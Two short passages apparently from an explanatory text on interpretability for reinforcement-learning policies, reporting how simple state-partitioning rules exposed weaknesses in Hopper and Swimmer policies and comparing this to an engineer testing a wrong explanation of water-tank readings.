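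Very simple rules were sometimes enough to expose a weakness in the policy. On Hopper, rule sets that divided all possible states into two regions did so in six of nine runs, and the best correction raised the reward by 5.8%. On Swimmer, two-region rule sets exposed a weakness in two of nine runs and more detailed ones in all nine, although the best improvement was only 2.5%. The rules didn't need to describe the network accurately, because the method tested each suspected weakness by measuring the altered policy's reward. They located the weakness but didn't explain how the network came to have it.

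The engineer at the water tanks can use the false explanation in the same way. If changing the tank 1 reading while holding the tank 3 reading steady doesn't change the voltage, the explanation is wrong, and the tank 3 reading is the next one to try.
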